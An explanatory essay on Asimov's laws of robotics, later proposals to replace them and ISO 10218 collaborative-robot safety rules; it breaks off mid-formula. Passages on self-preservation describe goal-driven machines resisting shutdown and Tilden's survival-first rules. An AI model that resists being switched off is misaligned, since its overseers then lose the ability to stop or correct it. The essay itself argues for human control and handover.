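# Rules for robots working near people, and whether robots should protect themselves

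## What do Asimov's laws say, and what does self-preservation mean for a robot?

The American writer Isaac Asimov set out the Three Laws of Robotics, rules of conduct for fictional robots, in his short story *Runaround* (1942). In order of priority, they require a robot not to harm people, to obey people, and to protect itself. Asimov wrote them to generate plots, but engineers and journalists still cite them when they discuss how real machines should behave around people.

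Real robots are more modest than the ones in the stories. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, the computing consultant Clarke (1993) describes a robot as a computer-enhanced machine, or as a computer with elaborate input and output devices. Sensors detect something in the robot's surroundings, a program works out a response, and motors carry it out.

### The laws and their order

Asimov's wording, slightly broken up, runs as follows:

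1. First Law: a robot "may not injure a human being", nor may it, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm".
2. Second Law: a robot "must obey the orders given it by human beings", unless those orders "would conflict with the First Law".
3. Third Law: a robot "must protect its own existence", so long as this does not bring it into conflict with the First or Second Law.

When Asimov began writing robot stories in 1940, he was tired of the usual plot, in which the machine destroyed its maker. That plot followed the pattern of Frankenstein and of Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), which made the word "robot" famous. Asimov's own robots were "machines designed by engineers", in a phrase that Clarke quotes, with safeguards built in. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* traces the wording of the laws to a conversation in December 1940 between Asimov and his editor,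 John W. Campbell. Asimov credited Campbell, who thought the laws were already implicit in Asimov's early stories. The First Law appeared alone in "Liar!" in May 1941, and all three appeared in "Runaround" in March 1942.

Decades later Asimov put another law above these and numbered it zero, so that a lower number still meant a higher priority. The Zeroth Law forbids a robot to harm humanity, or to let it come to harm by doing nothing. He had hinted at it in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), where computers that run the world's economy slightly harm individuals for the general good, and stated it outright in the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985). Each older law now applied only when it didn't conflict with the Zeroth Law. A robot could injure a person if sparing that person would violate the Zeroth Law, and protecting its own existence dropped from third priority to fourth.

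### The robot that went in circles

"Runaround" takes place on Mercury in 2015. Two engineers, Powell and Donovan, have come to reopen an abandoned mining station, but the photocell banks that shield them from the sun are failing, and they need a kilogram of selenium to repair the banks. Donovan sends their one modern robot, SPD-13 or "Speedy", to a selenium pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later it has not come back. Donovan has tracked its radio signal for two of those hours, and the plotted positions show that Speedy has gone round the pool four times in a rough circle. When the men ride out on two antique robots to find it, Speedy staggers about, recites Gilbert and Sullivan and runs off.

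Powell works out the cause by going through the laws one by one. In a robot's brain, each law sets up a "potential", a sort of pressure towards or away from an action, and the strongest pressure wins. Speedy's manufacturer had strengthened the Third Law because the robot cost as much as a battleship. The order to fetch the selenium produced an unusually weak pressure because Donovan had given it casually, with no hint that two lives depended on it. Near the pool, volcanic gas was seeping out of the ground, including carbon monoxide, which attacks iron. The danger rose as Speedy came closer, until at some distance the push away from the gas exactly equalled the pull of the order.

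The story has no equations, but the mechanism is easy to write down. Let O be the strength of the order, which is the same everywhere. Let D(r) be the danger at distance r from the pool, which grows as r shrinks, and let k be the weight that the manufacturer gave to self-protection. The robot advances while O is greater than k × D(r) and retreats while O is smaller, so it settles where

O = k × D(r).

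Ordinarily, O is larger than k × D even at the edge of the pool, so the two don't balance at any distance and the robot collects the selenium. Speedy had a high k and a low O, so they balanced well outside the pool. The balance fixes only the robot's distance from the pool, so the robot can still wander around the circle.

Donovan's first idea is to drive Speedy out of its circle by increasing the danger. The station has plenty of oxalic acid, which gives off carbon monoxide when heated. The antique robots throw two jars of it behind Speedy, who backs away from the fumes towards the men, then slows down and returns to the circle as the gas disperses. In the equation, this briefly raises D, so the solution for r increases and then falls back. Powell sees that changing the strength of either law can only move the point where the two balance.

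So Powell uses the First Law. He walks out into sunlight that his suit can withstand for twenty minutes, goes too far to get back unaided, and calls to Speedy that he is dying. The antique robot reacts first. Its makers built it never to move without a rider, but it comes after him and ignores his order to stop. Speedy hesitates, takes one step, recites some more, then recovers and carries him into the shade. Donovan then sends Speedy to a different pool with orders to get the selenium "at all cost", and the robot returns in about 42 minutes. Since Donovan changed both the pool and the wording, a reader cannot tell whether a firmer order would have been enough at the first pool.

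### Ranks or weights

Read literally, the laws form a strict ranking, in which no gain under a lower rule can outweigh a loss under a higher one. The Third Law applies only where it does not conflict with the Second, with no exception for expensive robots or offhand orders. Under a strict ranking, Speedy would have obeyed his order and walked into the gas, so the plot of "Runaround" depends on the laws not being strictly ranked.

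In "Runaround", Asimov treats the laws as competing pressures. The Second Law normally produces more pressure than the Third, but a designer or the tone of a command can alter these pressures. Clarke concludes that the laws are "not absolutes" and that their force varies with a robot's programming, circumstances, earlier instructions and experience. In Asimov's later novels, robots on planets other than Earth have a Third Law that is distinctly stronger relative to the Second, and they would question an order to destroy themselves. Only the First Law in "Runaround" seems to override the others regardless of circumstances. Powell says that the other two cannot stand against it, though he calls his attempt to invoke it desperate and is not sure that it will work on a robot in Speedy's condition.

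Clarke compares Speedy's situation to that of Buridan's ass, the donkey in a philosophical example that starves midway between two equal piles of hay. He suggests that a robot should recognise such a deadlock and then either choose arbitrarily or change something at random, for instance by moving a short distance, and reassess. The short move would not have helped Speedy, because a step inwards increases the danger and a step outwards reduces it, so the robot returns to its circle. Speedy would have had to pick one course and stick to it, as robots in Asimov's later novels do to break a tie.

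A strict ranking of the laws also causes problems, so the manufacturer would not necessarily have done better to leave the Third Law alone. In *The Laws Of Robotics*, an episode of his podcast on human-robot interaction, Bartneck (2021) reads out a scene from Asimov's *The Bicentennial Man* in which two bullies come across a robot called Andrew and decide to take him apart for fun. One of them proposes ordering Andrew to do it himself. Andrew has to lie there because obedience outranks self-preservation, and he can't fight back because he might hurt them. Under a strict ranking, an order given on a whim is enough to destroy the robot. Weighing the laws against each other would prevent this, but the robot might then also disregard a casual order on which somebody's life depends.

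Asimov seems to have noticed the gap, or at least to have avoided it when speaking. In a recording that Bartneck plays, Asimov says the Second Law requires robots to obey "qualified personnel", whereas the printed version requires them to obey human beings in general. Under the spoken version, Andrew could have ignored the bullies' orders.

"Little Lost Robot" (1947) has the same trade-off, this time involving the First Law. People in the story work for short periods near weak gamma radiation, which is harmless to them at those doses but destroys robots. The robots keep rushing in to save them and are wrecked. The owners respond by ordering robots whose First Law lacks the clause about inaction. As with Speedy, a safety rule was changed to protect expensive machines. The change saves the robots, but Clarke points out that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a person, knowing it could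 catch the weight in time, and then choose not to.

### The laws as a description of tools

Asimov returned to the laws in a November 1981 guest editorial for the home-computer magazine COMPUTE!, which the computing writer David Thornburg mentions in his discussion of androids. Asimov held that he deserved little praise for inventing the laws, because they apply to every tool people use. A good tool is safe to handle. It does its job efficiently, unless doing so would harm the user. It stays intact during use, unless the job or somebody's safety requires its destruction.

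The comparison works well for household objects. A knife has a handle to protect the user's hand. A ground-fault circuit interrupter cuts the power to a running appliance when some of the current doesn't return through the neutral wire, because the missing current may be passing through a person. The appliance stops doing its job to protect the user. A fuse melts to prevent a fire, so the Third Law gives way to the First.

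In these examples, the designer made all the judgements in advance, including how much danger is too much. A robot that moves about by itself has to detect danger and act on it while doing something else, so the comparison with a tool like a hammer is weaker.

### Three things that self-preservation can mean

In that recording Asimov explains the Third Law by saying that a robot is "an expensive piece of equipment". Self-preservation in this sense means protecting property. The owner does not want the machine damaged, so the manufacturer adds safeguards such as a sensor that stops it at the top of the stairs or a limit on the load that a joint will accept. Here, self-protection means engineered functions like these, which do not require the robot to have any idea of survival.

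The Third Law as printed requires a robot to protect itself unless an order or a human life requires otherwise. Clarke calls this a "survival instinct", which makes it sound stronger than it is, because the higher laws can override it completely. He reads the Second Law as requiring a robot to submit to dismantling if a human orders it, or even to dismantle itself as far as it can. But if a robot knows that it cannot save someone, the First Law no longer applies, and the Third keeps the robot from sacrificing itself in a futile attempt. Asimov's "Robot Dreams" shows how much the ranking matters. In the story, a robot dreams of a world where the first two laws are missing and the only one left is that a robot must protect its own existence.

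Self-preservation can also arise without a rule, as a by-product of pursuing almost any goal. Suppose Speedy had no Third Law, only the order to bring back selenium and enough intelligence to plan ahead. If the gas were going to destroy its knee joints before it got home, a sensible plan would still avoid the gas, because a broken robot can't deliver selenium. The same reasoning can apply to an off switch. A machine can't finish its task while it is off, so a system that pursues only the task has some reason to prevent or delay being switched off. This behavior is called shutdown resistance. The strength of this kind of self-preservation depends on the goal and on how far ahead the system plans, not on a rank that someone assigned, and deleting the Third Law would not remove it.

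A robot may back away from a hot furnace because it has a temperature cut-out, because it follows a rule about its own safety, or because damage would prevent it from making a delivery. These three kinds of self-preservation can look identical from the outside, but they differ in what it takes to override them. A technician can disable the cut-out, and an order can take priority over the safety rule. If the robot is protecting itself to complete a delivery, an order to stop may only be another obstacle to that goal.

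### The machines in question

How much this matters depends on the kind of robot. An industrial arm is a jointed machine, usually bolted to a factory floor, that welds, lifts or assembles. Clarke dates the first, Unimate, to 1958, and its builder traced his fascination with robots to reading Asimov as a teenager. A mobile service robot travels around a building to do jobs such as cleaning or making deliveries. Some, like the care robots in The Conversation's *Asimov's laws of robotics aren't the moral guidelines they appear to be*, fetch things for an elderly person and give reminders about medication. A humanoid is shaped roughly like a person so that it can work in places laid out for people. An unmanned military vehicle drives, flies or sails without a crew, and may be armed. The Conversation suggests that there is arguably nothing wrong with losing such machines in war, because they have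 no lives to lose.

People still measure all of these against the Three Laws. Singer (2009) complained in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* that the laws always seem to come up when people talk about robots and ethics. Nautilus' *Isaac Asimov Showed Us How to Avoid the AI Apocalypse* (2026) opens with Asimov's robot Speedy at the selenium pool, then discusses chatbots, which have no bodies to protect.

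A more practical use of the laws comes from South Korea, where plans to deploy humanoids have caused tension between workers and employers. In *Safety must come before profits in deploying humanoids*, a newspaper column, Park (2026), a professor of automotive engineering, considers what each law would require on an assembly line. Protecting people is hard where parts fall and workers move suddenly. Obedience is hard when a robot is told to work quickly but safely, because without clear priorities between the two it may hesitate or shut down, roughly as Speedy did. On the Third Law, Park notes that if a humanoid halts to save itself from damage and the line stops, it is not yet settled whether the manufacturer or the operator pays for the lost production.

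## Why are the laws not used as written, and what has been proposed instead?

The Three Laws leave open most of what a designer would have to decide before building a robot that follows them. Asimov did not define "harm", limit how far a robot must go to prevent it, or specify whose orders count. Clarke points out that these gaps gave Asimov the conflicts for many of his stories.

In 2009 Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, and David Woods, an Ohio State University researcher who studies how people work with machines, examined whether the robots of the day could follow each law. They found serious problems with each and wrote three replacements.

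### Harm, and how far to go to prevent it

A surgical robot that took the First Law's ban on injury literally could never make an incision. If "harm" is read as harm on balance, the robot has to weigh a certain wound against a probable cure. Widening the word to cover hurt feelings causes another problem. In Asimov's "Liar!", a mind-reading robot treats disappointment as an injury and tells people what they want to hear, and they suffer much more when they learn the truth. Murphy and Woods note that an act that looks cruel in the short run may be kind in the long run, and that cultures can differ in how they judge this.

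The clause about inaction covers any harm, however distant, unlikely or minor. A robot carrying medicines round a hospital might pass a patient who is unsteady on his feet, a visitor going outside for a cigarette and a cleaner on a ladder. Any of them may come to harm, and the robot could do something about it, so on a literal reading it has to stop, even though patients upstairs are waiting for their medicines. The clause makes no exception for risks that people choose to take, so the robot would also have to stop the visitor from smoking.

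A designer could limit the clause with a threshold. If p is the probability that someone will get hurt and s is the severity of the injury, the robot steps in only when

p × s > t.

This makes the clause usable, but the value of t determines most of what the robot does, and the First Law provides no basis for choosing it. If t is close to zero, the robot interferes constantly, while a high t lets it stand by during accidents it could have prevented. Deleting the clause would bring back the problem in "Little Lost Robot".

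Both parts of the First Law also depend on the robot recognising people and predicting what will happen to them. In 2009, many robots that supposedly recognised people were detecting heat or movement, which works only in restricted settings. Commercial security systems still had trouble recognising the face of a person standing in a fixed position. Murphy and Woods also cite the mathematician Norbert Wiener's older warning about literal-minded machines, which act on an internal model of the world and can't tell whether it matches the world they are in. If the model is wrong, a robot can injure someone while calculating that it is keeping the First Law.

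Murphy and Woods mainly object that the First Law makes the robot responsible for safety in everything that happens between it and people, whereas in law the robot is a product and its owner or manufacturer is liable. This objection would hold even if robots could see perfectly. After an accident, people look for whoever set the machine up badly or failed to stop it in time. Murphy and Woods think a robot would count as a moral agent only if it could take part in this process itself, by expecting to have to explain its decisions and facing consequences when others find the explanation inadequate. Intelligence alone would not be enough, because other people would also have to accept the robot as something that can answer for itself.

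### Whose orders count

The Second Law gives every human being's orders equal weight. If the owner of a delivery robot tells it to go left and a stranger tells it to go right, and neither route endangers anyone, the laws give it no way to choose. The bullies in *The Bicentennial Man* take advantage of the same problem.

A robot also has to understand an order before it can obey it. In 2009, computers could recognize spoken words fairly consistently and handle language in well-structured tasks, but they could not take part in open-ended conversation. People also give instructions without speaking, through gestures, posture and facial expressions. Experienced teams develop a shorthand that outsiders can't follow.

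Murphy and Woods would keep the Second Law's idea that a robot should take notice of the people around it. They ask whether a robot in a hospital corridor need only avoid hitting people, or should also acknowledge them with an "excuse me" or a nod of its camera. They also ask whether a passer-by could tell that a robot's two-way communication device can be used to report a fire. A rule about obeying orders covers neither case, because nobody has given the robot an order.

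### The bomb-disposal robot and the Roomba

Murphy and Woods were puzzled to find that many expensive commercial robots could not fully protect themselves. Because robots are expensive, the Third Law should be the easiest for manufacturers to adopt. Even the Roomba, a household vacuum cleaner that costs far less than those robots, detects stairs that it could fall down.

The extreme cases were military and bomb-squad robots, whose designers left every safety decision to a remote operator. The operator sees the site on a screen, after a delay and often through a badly designed interface, and may be tired, overloaded or under great stress. When something unexpected happens, the operator may react too late. Murphy and Woods compare the robot to an astronaut on another planet who must ask mission control for permission to duck.

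Engineers had known since the 1960s how to make software that blocks an operator's dangerous moves, and by the late 1980s they had built it into robots as a kind of reflex. Murphy and Woods suggest that it probably remained rare because it needs extra sensors, which customers don't want to pay for when they are overconfident that nothing unusual will happen. They give no sales or cost figures to support this.

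Another explanation fits their own point about blame. Nobody drives a Roomba, so the customer will blame the manufacturer if it falls down the stairs. A bomb-disposal robot has an operator to blame if it tips over, so the manufacturer has less reason to prevent the fall.

### Which objections have aged

The biggest change since 2009 has been in language. Large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text, now hold open-ended conversations and make sense of loosely worded requests. Machine vision has also improved a great deal, and a robot no longer has to infer that a warm moving object is a person. When the Chinese government published ethical guidelines for robot research in November 2026, it could define an intelligent robot by abilities that Murphy and Woods had found missing. According to IT之家's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则*, a report on a Chinese technology site,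 the definition covers robots that perceive, decide and carry out tasks by themselves in unstructured or changing surroundings. The definition indicates what officials now expect robots to attempt, though it doesn't measure how well any robot does this.

Recognition is still fallible, and the First Law allows for no errors. A camera that finds every person in a room still doesn't reveal what they intend to do. Better language understanding has strengthened one of the objections, because a robot that understands everybody, rather than only its trained operator, needs some way of deciding whose orders to ignore. Even with better sensors, people still have to decide what "harm" means, how far the inaction clause extends and who is liable.

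People still propose using the laws. In September 2026 Tyler Winklevoss, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Gemini, proposed applying them to AI. The wording is even harder to apply to software that has no body. A chatbot can't hit anyone, so "harm" would have to cover things like bad medical advice, a leaked secret or help with a crime. The Second Law requires obedience to humans, but a chatbot takes instructions from many strangers, often on behalf of a company with its own instructions. The Third Law fits least well, because a program's "own existence" could mean the running copy, the stored file or the service the company offers. Someone would have to decide which of these the software should protect, and why it should protect any of them.

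### Murphy and Woods's replacement laws

Murphy and Woods trace the trouble with the laws to the assumption that a robot has enough understanding and independence to make moral decisions, which they call functional morality. Asimov needed this assumption for his stories. Murphy and Woods contrast it with operational morality, which connects what a robot does to the decisions, assumptions and investments of the people who invent, make, commission and handle it. They argue that these connections will still matter however independent robots become. They take both terms from the book *Moral Machines* by the philosophers Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen.

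Their replacement laws, slightly broken up, are as follows:

1. A human "may not deploy a robot" unless the robot and the people working with it together meet "the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics".
2. A robot "must respond to humans as appropriate for their roles".
3. A robot must have enough "situated autonomy to protect its own existence", as long as this provides "smooth transfer of control to other agents" in keeping with the first two laws.

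The first law applies to people. Robots are already subject to safety regulations and liability laws, but Murphy and Woods complain that researchers on mobile robots had a poor record of following them. In 1995 a team from Carnegie Mellon University set out to drive an autonomous car from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles without all the necessary permissions, and had to stop in Kansas. Some research groups had come to prefer asking forgiveness to asking permission. Murphy and Woods also argue that a single accident can end a whole branch of research, even if nobody broke the law.

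Murphy and Woods want designers to begin with safety and add the interesting software later. Designers can be virtually certain that radio links will sometimes drop, even if they can't predict when. Yet robots often had no built-in instruction to return home when the signal was lost or to stop when satellite positioning failed. Murphy and Woods also ask for a written safety plan, and for a recorder like an aircraft's black box, so that investigators can find out what the robot was doing when something went wrong.

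The second law replaces obedience with responsiveness. The robot's designers have to work out who will meet it, what authority each person has and what each will expect. The robot might ignore a hacker, and it might ask someone who exceeds their authority to have a superior confirm the request. Under this law Andrew could have refused the bullies. The law also covers how the robot replies, so it might use ordinary speech with passers-by and brief signals with a trained team.

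Murphy and Woods's third law links a robot's self-protection to the smooth transfer of control, two things that Asimov kept separate. They link them because a robot that protects itself takes some control from a person, if only for a moment, and accidents often happen during such transfers. They cite decades of research on automation, including autopilots, showing that abrupt handovers contributed to failures. A person who has been watching a machine run itself may have to take over with little warning and little idea of what it was doing.

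Suppose an operator is driving a bomb-disposal robot up a staircase and it begins to tip. Under Asimov's laws, the operator's command to go forward outranks the robot's need to protect itself, so the robot keeps going and falls, unless that would hurt someone. Under Murphy and Woods's third law, the robot can stop and steady itself before the operator sees the problem. It must then return control in a way the operator can use, for example by holding a stable position and showing why it stopped. Murphy and Woods accept that the person can't always have complete control. In some aircraft, for instance, software may keep the plane within safe limits when a pilot would have too little time to react, and the pilot can't override it.

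The new third law gives self-protection more weight than Asimov's did, because self-protection can sometimes override a command. But it also adds the condition that a robot must not protect itself by refusing to hand over control, even if no one has given it an order. This condition quite directly addresses the worry about shutdown resistance, although Murphy and Woods were writing about clumsy handovers and did not discuss machines that try to stay switched on.

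The replacement laws also use undefined words, and "appropriate", "sufficient" and "smooth" are no more precise than "harm". But designers can define these words for one robot in one place. A hospital can list the roles of the people in its corridors and decide how the robot should respond to each of them, while nobody can list every way a person might come to harm. A robot that treats people according to their roles must still be able to tell a nurse from a visitor, and Murphy and Woods admit that, ironically, their laws call for more capable robots. They thought the second and third laws needed new research.

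### Adding laws, or giving them up

Fifteen years earlier, Clarke had instead tried to fill the gaps with more laws. The second half of his study, published in January 1994, added a rule that a robot must perform the duties for which it was programmed, since a robot with no current orders otherwise has no reason to do its job. He allowed for chains of command among robots, so that a robot must obey a superior robot and protect that robot's existence. Another rule forbids a robot to help design or build any robot that is not itself subject to the laws. In this scheme, as in Asimov's, self-protection gives way to human safety and human orders, but ranks above routine duties.

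A longer list answers some questions but raises others, because each new rule can conflict with the old ones. Clarke did not think his list solved the problem. He concluded that Asimov's stories, taken together, disprove the idea they began with, that a set of rules can reliably constrain robots' behavior. Murphy and Woods reached their objections by looking at sensors, operators and accidents, while Clarke mostly followed the logic of the fiction, which makes their agreement more persuasive.

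The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson objects to the laws on the robot's behalf. In *The Bicentennial Man*, the robot Andrew becomes an artist, buys his freedom and spends much of his long life trying to get the law to recognise him as human. Anderson's paper *Asimov's “Three Laws of Robotics” and Machine Metaethics*, first presented in 2005, argues that Asimov himself rejects the Three Laws in this story, because a being with Andrew's qualities should not have to be a slave to humans. The story challenges the Third Law as well as the Second. Andrew finally arranges an operation that will make him die, and when someone objects that the Third Law forbids this, he replies that letting his hopes die would have been the worse violation.

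This objection seems to depend on robots being like Andrew, and no existing robot has been shown to be like him. Anderson therefore argues that the laws are an unsatisfactory basis for machine ethics whatever the status of the machine. She draws on Immanuel Kant, who thought that animals have no moral standing but that people who are cruel to them also become hard towards other people. A law that lets bullies order a humanlike robot to dismantle itself could harden the bullies in the same way. We would need experiments, rather than Kant's claim about animals, to find out how far people's treatment of machines carries over to their treatment of each other.

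Anderson proposes starting with a program that advises people on ethical questions and leaves the decisions to them. This avoids having to judge a machine's moral status, because an adviser doesn't need rights. People can also check its advice before anyone acts on it.

At about the time Clarke was adding to the laws, the robotics physicist Mark Tilden proposed rules that put the robot's own survival first. Tilden built simple machines that were meant to survive unattended, and he dismissed his earlier work, which had followed Asimov's human-centred laws, as "wimpy". His three rules require a robot to protect its existence at all costs, to obtain and keep access to a power source, and to keep searching for better power sources. None of them mentions people. That may be tolerable in a small machine that can do little damage, but a strong robot following these rules would have none of the reasons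 Asimov gave for letting itself be switched off.

### Principles for the people who make robots

British researchers came to a view close to Murphy and Woods's first law at a workshop in September 2010. The two public bodies behind it, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, published the result in 2011 as five principles for designers, builders and users of robots:

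1. Designers should not make robots solely or primarily to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are the responsible agents, and robots are tools for achieving human goals.
3. Designers should make robots in ways that assure their safety and security.
4. Robots are manufactured things, and designers should not use them to exploit vulnerable people by evoking an emotional response or dependency. People should always be able to tell a robot from a human.
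5. It should always be possible to find out who is legally responsible for a robot.

These principles give the robot no duties, so there are none to rank. They also drop the Third Law. If a robot should avoid falling down the stairs, that is because its designer owes the owner a sound product. The exception for national security allows people to design robots that harm others, which the First Law rules out. Roboticists have broadly accepted the principles as a useful starting point, but the principles mix legal duties with ethical advice, which is partly why a 2016 workshop set out to revise them.

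The Chinese guidelines of 2026 continue in this direction in more detail. The artificial intelligence subcommittee of the national ethics committee for science and technology drafted them, and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued them on 30 November. Global Times' *China issues ethical guidelines for intelligent robot R&D to promote responsible innovation* is illustrated with a still from the film *I, Robot*, but the guidelines bear little resemblance to Asimov's laws. They set out five ethical principles for research and development: human well-being, safety under human oversight, privacy, fairness, and traceable responsibility.

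Under the guidelines, developers must keep a robot under effective human supervision at all times, and people must be able to pause, adjust or terminate its actions. 科技部's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), the Chinese science ministry's announcement of a general code of AI ethics, already gave people the right to halt an AI system at any time and made humans ultimately responsible for it. The robot guidelines add a mechanism for switching control between the robot and a person, similar to the handover in Murphy and Woods's third law. Murphy and Woods also wanted the robot to protect itself, but the main requirements of the Chinese guidelines do not include that duty.

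The guidelines also require robots to carry a conspicuous marker identifying them as robots, and forbid developers to disguise them as people. The Bulgarian writer Lyuben Dilov had already added a similar fourth law in a 1974 novel, under which a robot must establish its identity as a robot in all cases. The Chinese text is more specific than the British one about emotional dependency. It forbids developers of companion robots to optimise the system for longer use or stronger attachment. An inspector can look for that goal in a robot's training, but it is much harder to show that a designer meant to exploit somebody's feelings.

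*释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, quotes Gong Ke, a member of the subcommittee that drafted the guidelines, on why robots need rules beyond those for other software. Gong explains that engineers may be able to reverse a program's error, but a robot's error may be a physical act that nobody can undo. Another expert, Li Tao of Nankai University, interprets "putting people first" to mean that human safety takes priority when it conflicts with technical efficiency. This ranking is much like Asimov's, except that developers have to apply it. Li also insists that supervisors must actually be able to understand, judge and intervene, so by his standard a stop button is not enough if the person holding it can't follow what the robot is doing.

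The guidelines came out while China's robotics industry was growing quickly. Its larger companies took in 165.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, 24.5 percent more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026).

### Should the rules address the robot or the people?

Where responsibility is concerned, there is a strong case for addressing the rules to people. A court can fine a manufacturer, an employer can retrain an operator and an engineer can recall a faulty model, but none of these measures means anything to a robot. Rules addressed to the robot may also give people an excuse, because a company can say that the machine made the decision. Murphy and Woods noted that a related excuse was already common in 2009. Manufacturers and organisations blamed accidents on human error even when the system had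 been running by itself, which usually moves the blame to whoever stood nearest.

However, knowing who is responsible for a robot doesn't determine what it should do next. For example, if a care robot reminds an elderly man to take his tablets and he refuses, it can accept his decision, ask again in an hour or call a doctor. Accepting his decision respects his wishes but may endanger his health, while calling the doctor may protect his health but goes against his wishes. The manufacturer will be liable whichever the robot does, but isn't there to make the decision. The robot has to select one of the three actions itself, and whatever determines its choice is a rule for the robot, even if nobody has written it down.

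Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, make a general version of this reply. They argue that what machines do already has ethical consequences, and they expect machines to do more, so it would be dangerous to study only how people use them. They describe a program that, instead of following Asimov's laws, works out an ethical principle from examples of correct judgements and uses it to guide its own behaviour, though only within a narrow field. In a later interview, they and their colleagues describe the aim as ethical machines that do not depend on a preloaded hierarchy of laws. People still choose the examples, so they would be partly responsible for a bad principle.

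Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how well the maker can foresee the situations a robot will meet. If the designer has foreseen them all, the robot's rules are just the designer's decisions, and it matters little whether the rules address the robot or the designer. But a robot that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may meet a situation nobody considered and respond in a way nobody chose. For such robots, the Chinese guidelines place more duties on people. Developers must define the limits of the robot's authority, set points at which a person has to confirm a decision, and reassess the risks after a major change.

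A robot can ask a person to confirm a decision when there is time. The care robot can telephone a nurse about the tablets, but the robot tipping over on the staircase can't wait for an answer. A person has to choose the rule for such quick decisions in advance, and the robot has to apply it alone, so robots need rules of this kind as well as rules that require confirmation. None of these laws, principles or guidelines gives the robot's designer a speed, distance or force to work with, so engineers take those figures from safety standards.

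## What rules govern robots that share a workspace with people?

Factory engineers take most of these figures from ISO 10218, a safety standard for industrial robots from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. ISO published a thoroughly revised edition in February 2025 after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Part 1 covers the robot as its maker sells it, and Part 2 covers the work of the integrator, the firm that adds a gripper or tool, installs the robot among other machines and gets everything running.

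According to ISO (2025), Part 2 of the standard does not apply to military, police, medical, household or space robots, or to service robots that the public can approach. When an integrator mounts an arm on a mobile base, Part 2 also does not cover the hazards of the base driving around. It therefore applies mostly to robot arms in workplaces, around working adults.

### Why the standard covers applications

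A certificate for a robot arm alone could not cover every job, because the harm the arm can do depends partly on the tool attached to it. A light arm with rounded edges and a padded gripper might bump somebody's elbow while moving parts between trays and do no harm. With a blade attached, the same arm moving at the same speed can cut the elbow open.

Manufacturers sell light arms of this kind as "collaborative robots", or cobots. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, warn that people may believe a cobot's design makes it inherently safe and install it with too few safeguards. The standard's 2025 edition therefore moves away from the idea of a collaborative robot. A company can design, verify and validate only the application as collaborative, meaning a use in which people and the robot share a workspace during operation.

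A risk assessment determines whether an application is safe enough. The integrator lists what people will do near the robot, including cleaning it, freeing a jammed part and misusing it in reasonably foreseeable ways. For each hazard, the integrator estimates how badly it could hurt someone, how often people come near it and whether they could get out of the way. The integrator designs the hazard out if possible, and otherwise must control it with guards or sensors. Warnings and training address any remaining risk. This resembles the threshold test for the First Law's inaction clause, except that people weigh the risks in advance and have to answer for the threshold they choose.

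Safeguards can fail too, so engineers grade their reliability using performance levels, which run from a to e. Level d allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, and level b fewer than one per hundred thousand. The 2011 edition required level d for safety functions in general. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, Part 2 now lists almost every safety function a robot application might have and gives each one a default level. A designer who wants a different level has to do a more thorough risk assessment.

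Part 1 also divides robots into two classes. Class I robots are so weak that they can reasonably be judged to pose no significant hazard, and their controls usually need to reach only level b. Class II covers all other robots, which are the great majority. The American National Standards Institute's summary, *ISO 10218-1:2025*, mentions a test of the maximum force that a Class I robot can exert, so a manufacturer can't get the lighter requirements just by claiming that its robot is weak.

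The rules on contact with people come from the 2016 technical specification ISO/TS 15066, which ISO has absorbed into the new edition. Zanella and colleagues report that the contact limits moved unchanged into an annex of Part 2. Engineers still tend to cite them as ISO/TS 15066. The revised standard allows three kinds of collaboration: a person can guide the robot by hand, the robot can keep its distance, or it can limit the force of any contact.

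### Stopping and hand guiding

A robot near people has to stop reliably, whichever method the integrator chooses. In a protective stop, the robot halts automatically when a light curtain, floor mat or camera detects that someone has come too close, and it can resume work once the person has left. A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a dedicated button, which works independently of the robot's task software.

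The default performance level is d for the protective stop and the lower level c for the emergency stop, probably because workers rely on the protective stop all day but use the emergency stop only after something else has gone wrong. The 2025 edition adds a normal stop for occasions such as the end of a shift. This stop must bring the robot to rest without dropping its load. IBF Solutions says one purpose of the normal stop is to discourage workers from misusing the emergency button as an off switch.

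Engineers also classify stops by what happens to the power, using three categories from the electrical safety standard for machines:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the motors at once, and mechanical brakes hold the joints.
- Category 1 uses the motors to brake the robot under control, then cuts the power.
- Category 2 also brakes under control but leaves the power on, so the robot holds its position and can restart quickly.

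An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, which leaves the motors without power. Category 2 suits a short pause, provided a safety function checks that the robot is standing still. Cutting the power works well for an arm bolted to the floor, but a humanoid balancing on two legs may fall. ISO has been drafting a separate standard for such robots.

In hand guiding, a person holds a control near the robot's tool and leads the arm. A worker might steer a car seat into place this way while the motors carry its weight. The robot stands still until the worker has hold of the control, and then moves only while the worker keeps an enabling switch pressed. The switch commonly has three positions, so that the robot makes a protective stop if the worker either lets go or clenches a hand in fright. The standard also requires a reduced-speed function that limits the robot to at most 250 millimetres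 per second, about a sixth of walking speed.

### Keeping a distance

Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot based on its measured distance from a person. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* (Podgorelec, Uran and colleagues, 2023) defines the protective separation distance as the shortest distance at which the robot can still stop before it touches anyone. The researchers tested a laser scanner with an industrial arm that can lift 25 kilograms.

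To find that distance, imagine that someone starts walking towards the robot. The control system needs a moment to react, and during this time the robot continues at full speed. Then it brakes, which takes more time. The person keeps walking throughout. The gap at the start has to cover all of this movement, plus an allowance for what the sensors miss. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

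S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

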